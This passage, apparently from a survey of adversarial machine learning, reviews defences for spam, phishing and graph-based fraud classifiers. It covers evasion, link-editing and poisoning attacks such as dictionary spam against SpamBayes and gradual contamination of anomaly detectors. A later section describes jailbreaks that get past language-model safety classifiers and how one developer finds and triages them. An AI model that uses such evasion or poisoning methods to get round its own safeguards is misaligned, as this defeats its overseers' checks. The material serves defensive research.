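The attacker then computed the best response to each defence, knowing it fully. For each attack, 1,000 simulated cascades gave an estimate of how far it spread. The attacker's budget, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, limited the squared distance between the original and altered feature vectors. Every feature ran from 0 to 1, so even the largest budget let the attacker move one feature by at most a tenth of its range, or all 57 by about 1.3% each.

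Each bar in the charts is an average over ten random networks. The full method had the highest utility in nearly every case. The only exception was at a budget of 0.001, where the attacker could change so little that preparing for evasion hardly helped. As the budget grew, the other defences got much worse but the full method did not, so the gap was large at 0.01. It was widest on the scale-free networks, where accounts differ most in their number of connections.

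The single-threshold strategy usually came second and often beat retraining, even though it did not account for evasion, while retraining trained the classifier directly on the attacks. Yu and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and concluded that considering network topology was crucial.

### Other reasons why retraining may have lost

The star example suggests another explanation. The simulated attacker had to pass every detector in the network, so one strict account could make all the edited versions of an email useless. The attacker then used the original, which the ordinary classifier had learned to recognise. Because the attacker had to pass every detector, a defence that set even one threshold low enough would gain a great deal, whatever the shape of the network. Yu and colleagues did not report the thresholds their methods produced. They also did not test an attacker who would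 accept being caught at some accounts, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain against one.

The comparison also disadvantaged retraining by keeping its threshold at 0.5. Retraining often makes a classifier block more of everything, and the utility formula penalises blocked legitimate content heavily because it counts that content from all 64 starting points. Raising the retrained classifier's threshold slightly might have recovered much of the loss. None of the four defences used a single tuned threshold for all accounts, although that was the best choice in the star example, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of varying thresholds by account from the benefit of tuning any threshold at all.

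The test data had little to do with social networks. The emails come from *Spambase* (1999), whose creators collected spam from their postmaster and from people who had reported it. The legitimate mail came from their own work and personal files, so the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail in this collection. The features are the frequencies of 48 words and six characters, plus three measures of runs of capital letters.

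Nobody had shared these emails from account to account, so Yu and colleagues had to invent how they spread, drawing every link's weights at random between 0 and 1. Since no weight was negative, increasing any feature made an email spread faster. An email with longer runs of capitals, or more mentions of "george", would travel further than an otherwise identical one. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can exploit a relationship between content and spread when one exists, but not how strong that relationship is for real posts or how much an attacker could gain from it.

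Both sides also knew the network and all its weights exactly. A platform does know who follows whom, and researchers have ways to estimate link weights from data, but the weights change. A platform's ranking algorithm influences which posts people see, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the weight its algorithm gives to replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in 2026. In the study's simulations, 74.3% of the alternative weightings widened the gap in spread between misinformation and credible posts. A change to the ranking can thus alter how far an error spreads even when the links stay the same, and thresholds computed for the old ranking may not suit the new one.

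### Fairer evidence from targeted email

Three years earlier, Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015) had made the comparison with a tuned common threshold in a simpler experiment. *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* covers malicious emails written for particular people, such as the message that let attackers into the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2011. In their model, the attacker can target only a limited number of users, because many similar messages would raise an alarm. If the filter misses a malicious email to user $u$ with probability $f_u$, and a delivered one causes expected damage $L_u$, the attacker targets the users with the highest $f_uL_u$.

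Suppose a filter misses 10% of malicious emails, and a successful attack would cause damage of 5 through a manager's account and 1 through a clerk's. The expected damage is 0.5 for the manager and 0.1 for the clerk, so the attacker targets the manager. If the defender sets a stricter threshold for the manager, so that the filter misses only 2%, both figures are 0.1 and the attacker gains nothing by preferring either. The drawback is that the filter also blocks more of the manager's legitimate mail. Laszka and colleagues proved that the best defence often makes the expected damage, $f_uL_u$, equal for many users, though not for those who would lose too much legitimate mail or from whom the attacker has little to gain.

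They tested this with 31 simulated users and classifiers trained on *Spambase* and on Enron mail. Their user-specific thresholds led to lower expected losses than two thresholds shared by all users, however many users the attacker could target. They had tuned one of the shared thresholds on the assumption that the attacker would choose the users whose targeting would cause the largest losses. The attacker does this when everybody has the same threshold, so this was the best shared threshold available. The advantage over it must come from treating users differently.

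The evidence for individual thresholds is stronger when accounts differ in how much damage an attack on them would do. It doesn't extend directly to social networks, because in this model emails don't spread beyond their recipients and the attacker cannot alter their content. Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, extended individual thresholds to attackers who try one user after another, and noted that real filters typically use the same threshold for everyone.

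Individual thresholds may not need a central manager. In *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016) studied users who each independently choose a threshold in their own interest. They proved that a Nash equilibrium always exists, is unique, and is as good for the users as a whole as any coordinated choice. This is less likely to hold on a social network, because a careless user also exposes everyone to whom the item then spreads, and has no selfish reason to prevent that.

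### Retraining combined with individual thresholds

No one seems to have replicated or directly extended the experiment by Yu and colleagues. *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (2018) models a similar contest, but the messages reach voters through advertising channels and the voters do not pass them on.

The most obvious missing test would combine retraining with individual thresholds. A defender can use both, because retraining changes the scores and the thresholds determine what each account does with them. After each round of retraining, the defender would recompute the thresholds for the new scores, let the attacker choose a new starting account and a new disguise, and add the disguised items to the training data. The attacks from earlier rounds should stay in the data, as in RAD. However, RAD's bound would not cover the result, because it limits the loss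 on individual items and not how far they spread.

Itkin's simulations suggest that a defender should begin by improving the classifier's accuracy. He varied that accuracy and, separately, how much more severely a regulator treated flagged accounts that connect communities. His measure of harm combined mistakes at those accounts with the cost of enforcement. Replacing the worst classifier with a perfect one reduced harm from about 0.089 to 0.040, while the extra severity had only a small effect. With the worst classifier, greater severity tended to increase harm slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. The simulated classifier made random mistakes and faced no attacker trying to evade it, so these results don't show how much accuracy retraining would preserve under attack.

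## Classifiers that use links between items

The detectors in Yu and colleagues' experiment scored each email from its own features, and the network affected only how far the email spread. Other classifiers use links as evidence. A search engine may treat a web page as trustworthy because many pages link to it, and a social network may treat an account as suspicious because its friends are fake. Attackers respond by changing the links. Torkamani (2013) writes in a project report, *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, that when search engines began to count incoming links, spammers posted comments on unrelated blogs with links back to their own sites.

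Collective classification labels all the items in a network together, using both their features and their links. *Collective Classification in Network Data* (Sen, Namata and colleagues, 2008) compares four widely used methods. One common approach gives every item a starting reputation score and passes the scores along the links, so each item's final score also depends on its neighbours. According to *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019), companies have used such methods to detect malware and fraudulent accounts.

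### How one link changes several predictions

Suppose a spammer owns four accounts, A, B, C and D, linked in a chain in that order. A's posts look malicious, and the other accounts' posts look slightly innocent. The classifier chooses the labelling with the highest total score. Labelling A malicious adds 3 points, labelling any other account malicious subtracts 0.5, and each link between two accounts with the same label adds 2.

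| Accounts labelled malicious | Total with all three links | Total without the link A–B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| A | 7 | **7** |
| A, B | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 |
| A, B, C, D | **7.5** | 5.5 |

None of the other eleven labellings scores more than 4.5. With all three links, the classifier catches all four accounts. If the spammer deletes the link between A and B, then B, C and D all pass as benign, even though their posts are unchanged and C and D keep all their links.

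RAD stores attacks as altered versions of single items, which doesn't work here. D now passes even though its features and its own links are unchanged, so adding a copy of D to the training data would teach the classifier nothing new. The training example has to be the whole altered network, with the correct labels for all four accounts.

Searching for attacks one account at a time can also fail. Suppose A has a second link, to C. If only B drops its link to A, the classifier still catches everyone because A and C remain linked. The same happens if only C drops its link. If both drop their links, three accounts pass. An oracle that tested the two edits separately would find no benefit in either.

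### Joint prediction when the attacker edits features

The scoring rule in the example is a small associative Markov network, a model in which linked items tend to have the same label. Its score for a labelling $y$ is

$$h(w,x,y)=\sum_i w^{y_i}\cdot x_i+\sum_{(i,j)\in E:\ y_i=y_j} w_e^{y_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of item $i$, $E$ is the set of links, and training chooses the feature weights $w^{k}$ and link weights $w_e^{k}$ for each label $k$. With two labels, a fast algorithm finds the best labelling exactly.

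Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in the conference paper *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, trained this model against an attacker who may change up to $D$ yes/no features anywhere in the network. For every wrong labelling $y$ and every permitted alteration $x$, the true labelling $\hat y$ should satisfy

$$h(w,x,\hat y)\ \ge\ h(w,x,y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)-\xi$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of wrong labels in $y$, and $\xi$ is a shortfall that training penalises. This gives a huge number of conditions, but only the worst one matters. Torkamani and Lowd wrote the search for it as a linear maximisation program, then replaced that with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Training became a single convex problem that standard software can solve without a retraining loop. With two labels, it gives the best possible weights against the worst attack. As in Teo and colleagues'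 method, this works because the attacker's only aim is to maximise the defender's loss.

Torkamani describes tests on three kinds of network:

- ten artificial networks of 100 nodes, in which half the nodes had features too ambiguous to classify without links
- political blogs from a 2004 collection of 1,490, with words collected from them again in 2012
- Reuters news articles on four topics, each linked to the two most similar articles

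The attacker knew the weights and could alter a number of features equal to at most 25% of the number in the data. Under attack, the robust classifier consistently made the fewest errors in a comparison that included an ordinary associative network, an SVM without links, and Teo and colleagues' method, which prepares for an attacker but ignores links. When no data was altered, training the robust classifier against an attacker with a 20% limit raised its error rate by less than one percentage point on the artificial and Reuters data, and slightly lowered it on the blogs.

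On the blogs, the ordinary associative network's error rate rose sharply once the attacker could change enough features. In some tests, so many nodes were then mislabeled that the links spread the errors, and the network did worse than the SVM that ignored links. Random changes to the same number of features did little harm to any method.

### Joint prediction when the attacker edits links

Torkamani's attacker could not add or delete links, and he expected that allowing this would almost certainly make the training problem non-convex. In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) minimised a convex upper bound instead. They gave each link a variable that is 1 if the attacker keeps it and 0 if the attacker deletes it. A link adds to the score only if it is kept and both its ends have the same label, so the score includes a product of three variables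 for each link. They replaced each product with simpler constraints, let the variables take fractional values, and used the dual as Torkamani and Lowd had done. For added links, they considered only pairs of nodes with different labels, since linking two nodes with the same label would usually help the classifier.

They proved a limit on how far the resulting training objective can be from the optimum, but the limit grows in proportion to the number of links, so it is a weak guarantee for large networks. The experiments, which are better evidence, used four networks of 852 to 1,192 nodes (Reuters articles, university web pages, and papers from the Cora and CiteSeer citation collections), with half of each for training and half for testing. After the attacker changed a small share of the links, the ordinary associative network was less accurate than an SVM that ignored links. The robust version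 lost accuracy much more slowly and stayed more accurate than the SVM even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. Attacks did more damage when the features were less informative and the classifier had to rely more on links.

The Reuters and web-page networks are poor models of a real attack because Zhou and Vorobeychik created the links by connecting each document to the three with the most similar text. An attacker could not cut such a link without rewriting a document, which would change its features too. The robust classifier also did better on Cora and CiteSeer, where the links are real citations.

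### Graph neural networks

Most recent work on this problem uses graph neural networks, which learn how to combine information from neighbouring nodes. Each node starts with its feature vector. In each layer, the network mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours and applies learned weights to the result. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest types, a layer computes

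$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(W\sum_j \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours, $d_i$ is the number of nodes in that sum, $W$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. The last layer produces a score for each category.

After two layers, a node's score depends on nodes up to two links away. An edited link can therefore affect predictions for nodes it doesn't connect, as in the four-account example. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes this as a vulnerability specific to graphs.

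The formula also suggests why well-connected nodes are harder to attack. If the layer took a plain average, a new neighbour would supply a quarter of the information for a node that had two neighbours but only about 1% for a node that had 99.

### Training against edited links

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the aim of adversarial training as

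$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_i l\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ contains the network's parameters and $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of altered networks that the attacker can produce from the original network $G$. In the adversarial risk that RAD bounds, each malicious item has its own attack inside the sum. Here the maximum is outside the sum, because one altered network $\tilde G$ determines all the predictions.

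RAD's bound still holds in principle if the defender treats the whole network as one item and keeps every altered copy. But Gosch and colleagues attack the current classifier at each step, train on the altered network and then replace that network with a new one, so the bound does not apply to their method.

A link is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it in small gradient steps. Attackers usually get around this by giving each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1. A higher number makes the pair a stronger candidate for flipping, which means adding a missing link or deleting an existing one. The attacker adjusts these numbers by gradient steps and converts them to whole edits at the end.

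The number of pairs makes the search expensive. A network of research papers from the arXiv repository has 169,343 nodes and therefore about 14.3 billion pairs, and an earlier training method would have needed several terabytes of memory for it. The attack that Gosch and colleagues designed, LR-BCD, examines only a random selection of pairs at a time:

1. Draw a random block of pairs.
2. Use the gradient to raise the numbers for the pairs whose flipping would do the most damage.
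3. Go through the pairs from the highest number to the lowest, accepting each flip unless it would exceed the budget for the whole network or for either of the two nodes.
4. Replace the least useful pairs with new random ones and repeat.

On the arXiv network, training with this attack used less than 20 gigabytes of memory and took about ten seconds per pass. The full training can still take a long time, because each pass includes 20 attack steps and there can be 3,000 passes.

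Earlier attacks on many nodes at once limited only the total number of edits to the network. On Cora-ML, a citation network in which most papers have fewer than three links, a 5% budget allows 798 edits. The attacker can use them to replace all the links of many papers, which removes the useful information those links carried. When Gosch and colleagues trained a classifier against such an attacker on a small social network, it learned to ignore the links almost completely. Limiting the edits at each node keeps the useful evidence in the training examples, as fixing the conserved features did for PDF malware.

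### Test nodes that were present during training

Before 2023, several papers reported that adversarial training made graph neural networks more robust. Gosch and colleagues list eight, all of which tested the classifier on nodes that were in the graph during training, though without their true labels. This setup is standard when the graph is not under attack, but it makes the robustness results misleading.

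A classifier could store a copy of the original network and use that copy when an attacker presents an altered one. This classifier would be perfectly robust on the known nodes and lose no accuracy, but it would be useless for a network that gains new nodes.

Earlier methods of adversarial training for these classifiers often used self-training, in which a first classifier guesses the missing labels and a second one trains on the guesses. The guesses come from the unaltered network, so they leak information about it. When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on the Cora dataset, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could even reduce robustness. A more flexible classifier was almost perfectly robust to very strong attacks, because it had memorised which guess went with which features.

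They then repeated the work with the test nodes left out of training and a different classifier, GPRGNN, which first scores each node from its features and then adds the scores of nodes up to ten links away, with a learned weight for each distance. The table gives the percentage of test nodes classified correctly, first on unaltered data and then under attack. The attacker could make edits equal in number to about 25% of the test nodes' links, with edits at any one node limited to half its number of links.

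| Network | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 72.0 / 45.3 | 74.2 / 50.8 | 73.7 / 70.1 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 / 48.5 | 83.5 / 57.0 | 83.3 / 74.4 |
| Pubmed (medical papers) | 77.4 / 52.8 | 78.8 / 54.0 | 80.5 / 74.7 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 74.6 / 35.4 | 72.8 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 62.8 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia articles) | 42.0 / 15.8 | 40.0 / 28.4 | 37.8 / 33.8 |

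Adversarial training helped on every network and noticeably reduced clean accuracy only on Squirrel. The choice of classifier mattered as much as the training. On CiteSeer, adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy under attack from 45.3% to only 56.2%. A GCN always combines information from a node's neighbours in the same way, whereas GPRGNN can learn to give less weight to information from the distances at which the attack does the most harm.

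The limit on edits per node makes this attacker fairly weak. The limit is half the node's number of links, rounded down, so the attacker can't edit the links of a paper that has only one. But the gain does not depend on that limit. When the attacker had only the overall budget, the GCN got 38.0% right on CiteSeer and GPRGNN trained against the same kind of attack got 64.3%. GPRGNN trained with the per-node limit got 60.9%, so training against a somewhat different attacker lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

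Another test did not rely on any particular attack. It created many random versions of the network by deleting 60% of the links and adding a few, then took a majority vote of the classifier's predictions across them. A mathematical argument established, with high confidence, which votes no attacker could change by adding three links. This guarantee does not extend to a single run of the classifier. On CiteSeer, the share of nodes with a correct and guaranteed vote was 1.7% for the GCN, 44.1% for GPRGNN and 69.1% for GPRGNN after adversarial training.

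### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Many defences for graph neural networks remove or discount suspicious links instead of generating attacks. They look for a property that distinguishes an attacker's links from ordinary ones, such as joining two very different nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 defences and found that almost nobody had tested them against an attacker who knew the defence. Such an attacker can choose links that the filter accepts.

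One study tested seven popular defences, chosen before any experiments were run, with an attack designed for each. It measured robustness by adding up how far a defence's accuracy stayed above that of a classifier that ignores links, as the attacker's budget grew. Robustness was on average 40% lower under the new attacks than in the usual tests. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. One of them classified less than 24% of Cora-ML correctly after the attacker had changed 2% of the links.

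Adversarial training, which was not among the seven, has some protection against this mistake because each training attack targets the current version of the classifier. Gosch and colleagues also computed a new attack against each finished classifier. The results do rule out a kind of retraining that takes less computation, in which the defender generates attacks once against an undefended GCN and assumes that later attacks will resemble them. *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats the warning about filters based on a single property, and describes a detector that learns from generated attack links instead of relying on a property its designers chose.

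Recent results still depend on how the tests are done. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks. Researchers usually choose their targets by how confident the classifier is, which leaves out many well-connected nodes. The attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of these well-connected nodes, even when the classifier had no defence. This is partly because the limit on edits was the same for every target, while Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to change a node's label usually grows in proportion to its number of links.

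In the same benchmark, a defence called GNNGuard kept the attackers' average success rate to about 5% on three citation networks when they could change one link after training. But the test nodes were present during training, and Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around a defence's main mechanism. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found GNNGuard and six other defences less robust than reported. On another network, GNNGuard achieved a perfect score by deleting every link.

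### Choosing which nodes to label

A defender can also make attacks harder by choosing which nodes to investigate and label for training. Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, noticed that a GCN classified a node more reliably if many of its neighbours had been in the training set. They tried two ways of choosing the 10% of nodes to label. One took the best-connected nodes in each category. The other, greedy cover, repeatedly picked whichever node had the most neighbours with few or no links to the training set.

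They tested this against a poisoning attack, in which the classifier trains on the altered network. The table shows how many links near the targets the attacker had to change, on average, to succeed against half or 80% of them.

| Nodes labelled for training | CiteSeer, half | CiteSeer, 80% | Cora, half | Cora, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 3.4 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| Random 30% | 6.7 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
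| Best-connected 10% | 10.9 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 29.3 |
| Greedy cover 10% | 8.7 | 27.9 | 9.2 | 17.0 |

Labelling the best-connected tenth of the nodes made attacks harder than labelling three times as many at random did. Knowing the selection rule helped the attacker little, although the modified attack was cautious and avoided edits that would change the training set. On a network of political blogs, choosing the best-connected nodes sometimes made attacks much easier. Greedy cover still helped there, but it reduced the F1 score on unaltered data from 0.952 to 0.911. Neither method helped much in simulated networks whose nodes had similar numbers of links.

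Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, report that these choices of labels often add to the protection from the best recent defences. Their experiments tested poisoning, so they don't show how much choosing labels carefully would add to adversarial training against evasion.

### Fraud detection and the attacker's control over links

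Gosch and colleagues' results show that training on generated attacks can work when attackers edit links, provided that the generated attacks alter the network as a whole while leaving most nodes with informative links, and that the classifier can change how much it relies on a node's neighbours. However, most of this evidence comes from citation networks, where nobody was trying to evade detection. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have largely confined adversarial training to specific datasets and types of network.

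In fraud detection, a limit on the number of edits poorly describes what an attacker can do. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, point out that adding new accounts is more feasible than altering existing links, because altering links requires privileged access. A fraudster can open fifty accounts and link them to one another, but can't end a friendship between two honest users. A training attack for a fraud detector should therefore add accounts and edit only the links that the fraudster controls. An attack that rewires honest accounts would train the detector to give less weight to evidence that a real fraudster cannot change.

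The attack should alter features as well as links. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) examined classifiers that average information from each item's neighbours, using fraud data from Amazon and Yelp. In up to 75.8% of the cases checked, changing a single feature and no links was enough to make the prediction wrong.

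## Retraining on attacks found by people and in live use

An attack oracle produces only the alterations its designer allowed for. Live traffic contains whatever attackers try, and people paid to attack a classifier can use ideas that no search procedure includes. But an attacker has to make the attack, and someone has to notice that it worked and label it, before the defender can retrain the classifier and release the new version.

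### Relearning at Hotmail

For an early spam filter, Microsoft had 20 users collect and label their own mail, trained the filter on that collection and then did not update it for many months. This worked while spam hardly changed. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes the replacement, in which Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers every day to label a message sent to them as spam or legitimate. Training a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages took about an hour.

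Labelling took longer than retraining. A service of Hotmail's size could receive more than a billion spam messages a day, so the volunteers labelled roughly one message in 10,000. If a filter needs 20 labelled examples to detect a new trick, spammers will have sent about 200,000 messages using it before the filter has enough labels, however often the owner retrains. A spammer who changes tricks after every 100,000 messages stays ahead of the labels. Twice as many volunteers would halve the delay but would also double the labelling work.

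Some tricks took longer to counter because the filter had no feature for them. In *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, Sharma and Lewis point out that there are endless ways to misspell a word, and that engineers had to keep adding the new spellings to the filter's features. They call the resulting delay a "spam counter lag".

Spammers also tested the filters by opening Hotmail accounts and sending themselves messages until they knew what would get through. One way of hiding words in a message's formatting code appeared in 5% of Hotmail's spam in 2003 and had vanished by 2004, after filters began to detect it. A related trick with many more variants rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Some of Hotmail's new techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment.

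Goodman and his co-authors could not tell whether spam was getting harder to detect or whether spammers were rotating through the same tricks. Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old, but old and new mail was about equally hard to filter. The answer affects how much old mail a filter's owner should keep for training. If old tricks return, a filter trained only on the latest mail has to relearn them, which keeping old examples, as RAD does, avoids.

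### When only the attacker sees the attack

People who receive spam can report it, but the person who receives a harmful answer from a language model is usually the one who tried to get it. Developers therefore run safety classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's replies and block the dangerous ones. A prompt that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to misuse it has good reason not to report it, so developers have to search for jailbreaks themselves.

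Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. It also hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and has prepared a range of quick responses. Checking reports takes staff time. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the programme was open only to invited researchers so that the company could give them timely feedback.

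A report of a successful attack can also be wrong. SecurityWeek describes a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public. If a developer added such text to the training data as a successful attack, the classifier would learn to block harmless answers.

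Even a genuine transcript can be hard to label. A hired security tester and a criminal may send the same request, and as Anthropic explains in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, they differ in who is asking and with what authorisation. The text doesn't contain that information, so retraining on more text cannot separate the two cases. The same difficulty arose with Flash malware whose altered files had the same features as harmless ones. Anthropic blocks these security requests in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

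The classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of stopping the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin protects users until the classifier is retrained, because a new attack has to look clearly safe to pass. It also means that the system refuses some of the work security professionals ask it to do.

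Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks in this field. The grade depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools would, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A developer with more reports than its staff can handle could use these grades to decide what to fix first.

None of these channels helps with traffic that the classifiers never screen, and that traffic produces no flagged examples for later training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

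### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled spam

Retraining on incoming mail lets spammers write part of the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how much damage this can do to SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the organisation switches it off.

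The attack exploits the way SpamBayes scores words. If a word occurs in a share $s$ of the spam in the training data and in a share $h$ of the legitimate mail, its raw score is

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

A score near 1 indicates spam. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the most indicative words into a score for the message. By default it delivers messages that score up to 0.15, blocks those above 0.9 and marks the rest "unsure".

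If a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones has a spam score of 0.04. Adding 100 spam messages from an attacker that all contain the word raises its score to 0.67. The same attack on a common word, found in 500 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones, raises its score only from 0.20 to 0.23. The damage comes mostly from the less common words, and if the attacker's messages contain a whole dictionary, the filter learns to treat many of these words as signs of spam.

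Careful labelling doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's messages really are spam and the owner labels them correctly. In the experiments, 101 messages filled with words from Usenet discussion groups, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Counting messages understates the attacker's effort, because each one was enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

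A second attack targeted one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guessed some of its words and put them into 300 spam messages, which were added to a training set of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 12 of 20 target messages.

Lowd and Meek protected their filters by training on spam padded with innocent words. A poisoner also supplies padded spam, but the two cases differ in which words the spam contains and how many. A filter can still work after it learns to discount a few hundred words that spammers overuse, but not after it learns to discount most of the language. An owner who retrains on every evasion attempt is therefore vulnerable even to spam that the filter blocks, as long as that spam enters the training data.

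### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures the harm that each new message would do:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail already in the collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
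4. Repeat with five random draws, and discard the new message if the average harm is too great.

The small training sets make the effect of a single message visible. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly, out of about 25, by at least 6.8 on average. Each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

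RONI failed against the targeted attack because the message the attacker wanted to block had not arrived yet and so could not be among the test messages. RONI might also discard useful examples. After an evasion attack, a filter needs to learn from spam padded with good words, but RONI might reject that spam because training on it may slightly reduce the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail. The 120 messages were a random sample of spam, so the experiment does not show how RONI would treat evasive spam.

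Nelson and colleagues' other defence kept the poisoned messages and used half the training data to choose new values for the filter's two thresholds. The filter then never blocked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam "unsure" even when attack messages were only 1% of the data. The owner would have had to sort that mail by hand.

### Gradual contamination

A patient attacker can avoid sending anything conspicuous. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the attacker moved a detector's sphere by planting harmless-looking points. The detector kept all its data, so each planted point moved the centre less than the one before, and moving it three radii took about 19,000 points.

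Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied the more realistic case of a detector with limited memory, which has to forget old traffic to keep up with legitimate changes. In the simplest version, the detector gives each accepted point $x$ a fixed weight and moves its centre $c$ to

$$c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c)$$

where $n$ is the number of points it remembers. A point planted at the edge of a sphere with radius $r$ moves the centre by $r/n$, and the thousandth such point moves it just as far as the first. With $n=1{,}000$, the attacker needs only 3,000 points to cover three radii. For ten radii the figures are 10,000 points with limited memory and about 22 million with unlimited memory.

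These figures assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. Honest traffic pulls the centre back, and Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker's progress has a strict limit if the attacker controls only a fixed share of the traffic. A short calculation shows why. Let the attacker's share be $\nu$, and let the centre have moved a distance $d$ from the average honest point. The attacker's points push it forward by $\nu r/n$ per arrival on average, and honest points pull it back by $(1-\nu)d/n$. The two balance at

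$$d=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

so an attacker with 10% of the traffic can never move the centre, on average, by more than about a ninth of the radius.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point. But as the sphere moves, it leaves some legitimate traffic outside, and rejected points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector with a capped false positive rate, which again lets the owner make the attack as hard as they like. Their experiments with real web traffic and real attacks confirmed that the bounds were close to what an attacker could achieve.

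An email service could apply the first idea by limiting how much of its training data comes from any one sender. But a spammer can spread messages over many hijacked computers, which at least one supplier rented out for $3 a month each when Goodman and his co-authors were writing.

### Paying people to find failures

A developer can pay people to attack a classifier rather than wait for real attackers. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this for a text classifier in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They were interested in systems for which even one failure could be catastrophic, and used a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

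They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. Three kinds of attack then supplied new examples, with retraining after each:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score as safe.
- A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the successful passages. Ziegler and colleagues kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through, and contractors labelled 12,514 of them.
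- Contractors produced another 4,904 passages with the help of a rewriting tool.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The tool was in effect running a greedy coordinate search, changing one word at a time, while the contractor checked that the passage still described an injury, a check that no program available to the researchers could do reliably.

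The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one new failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

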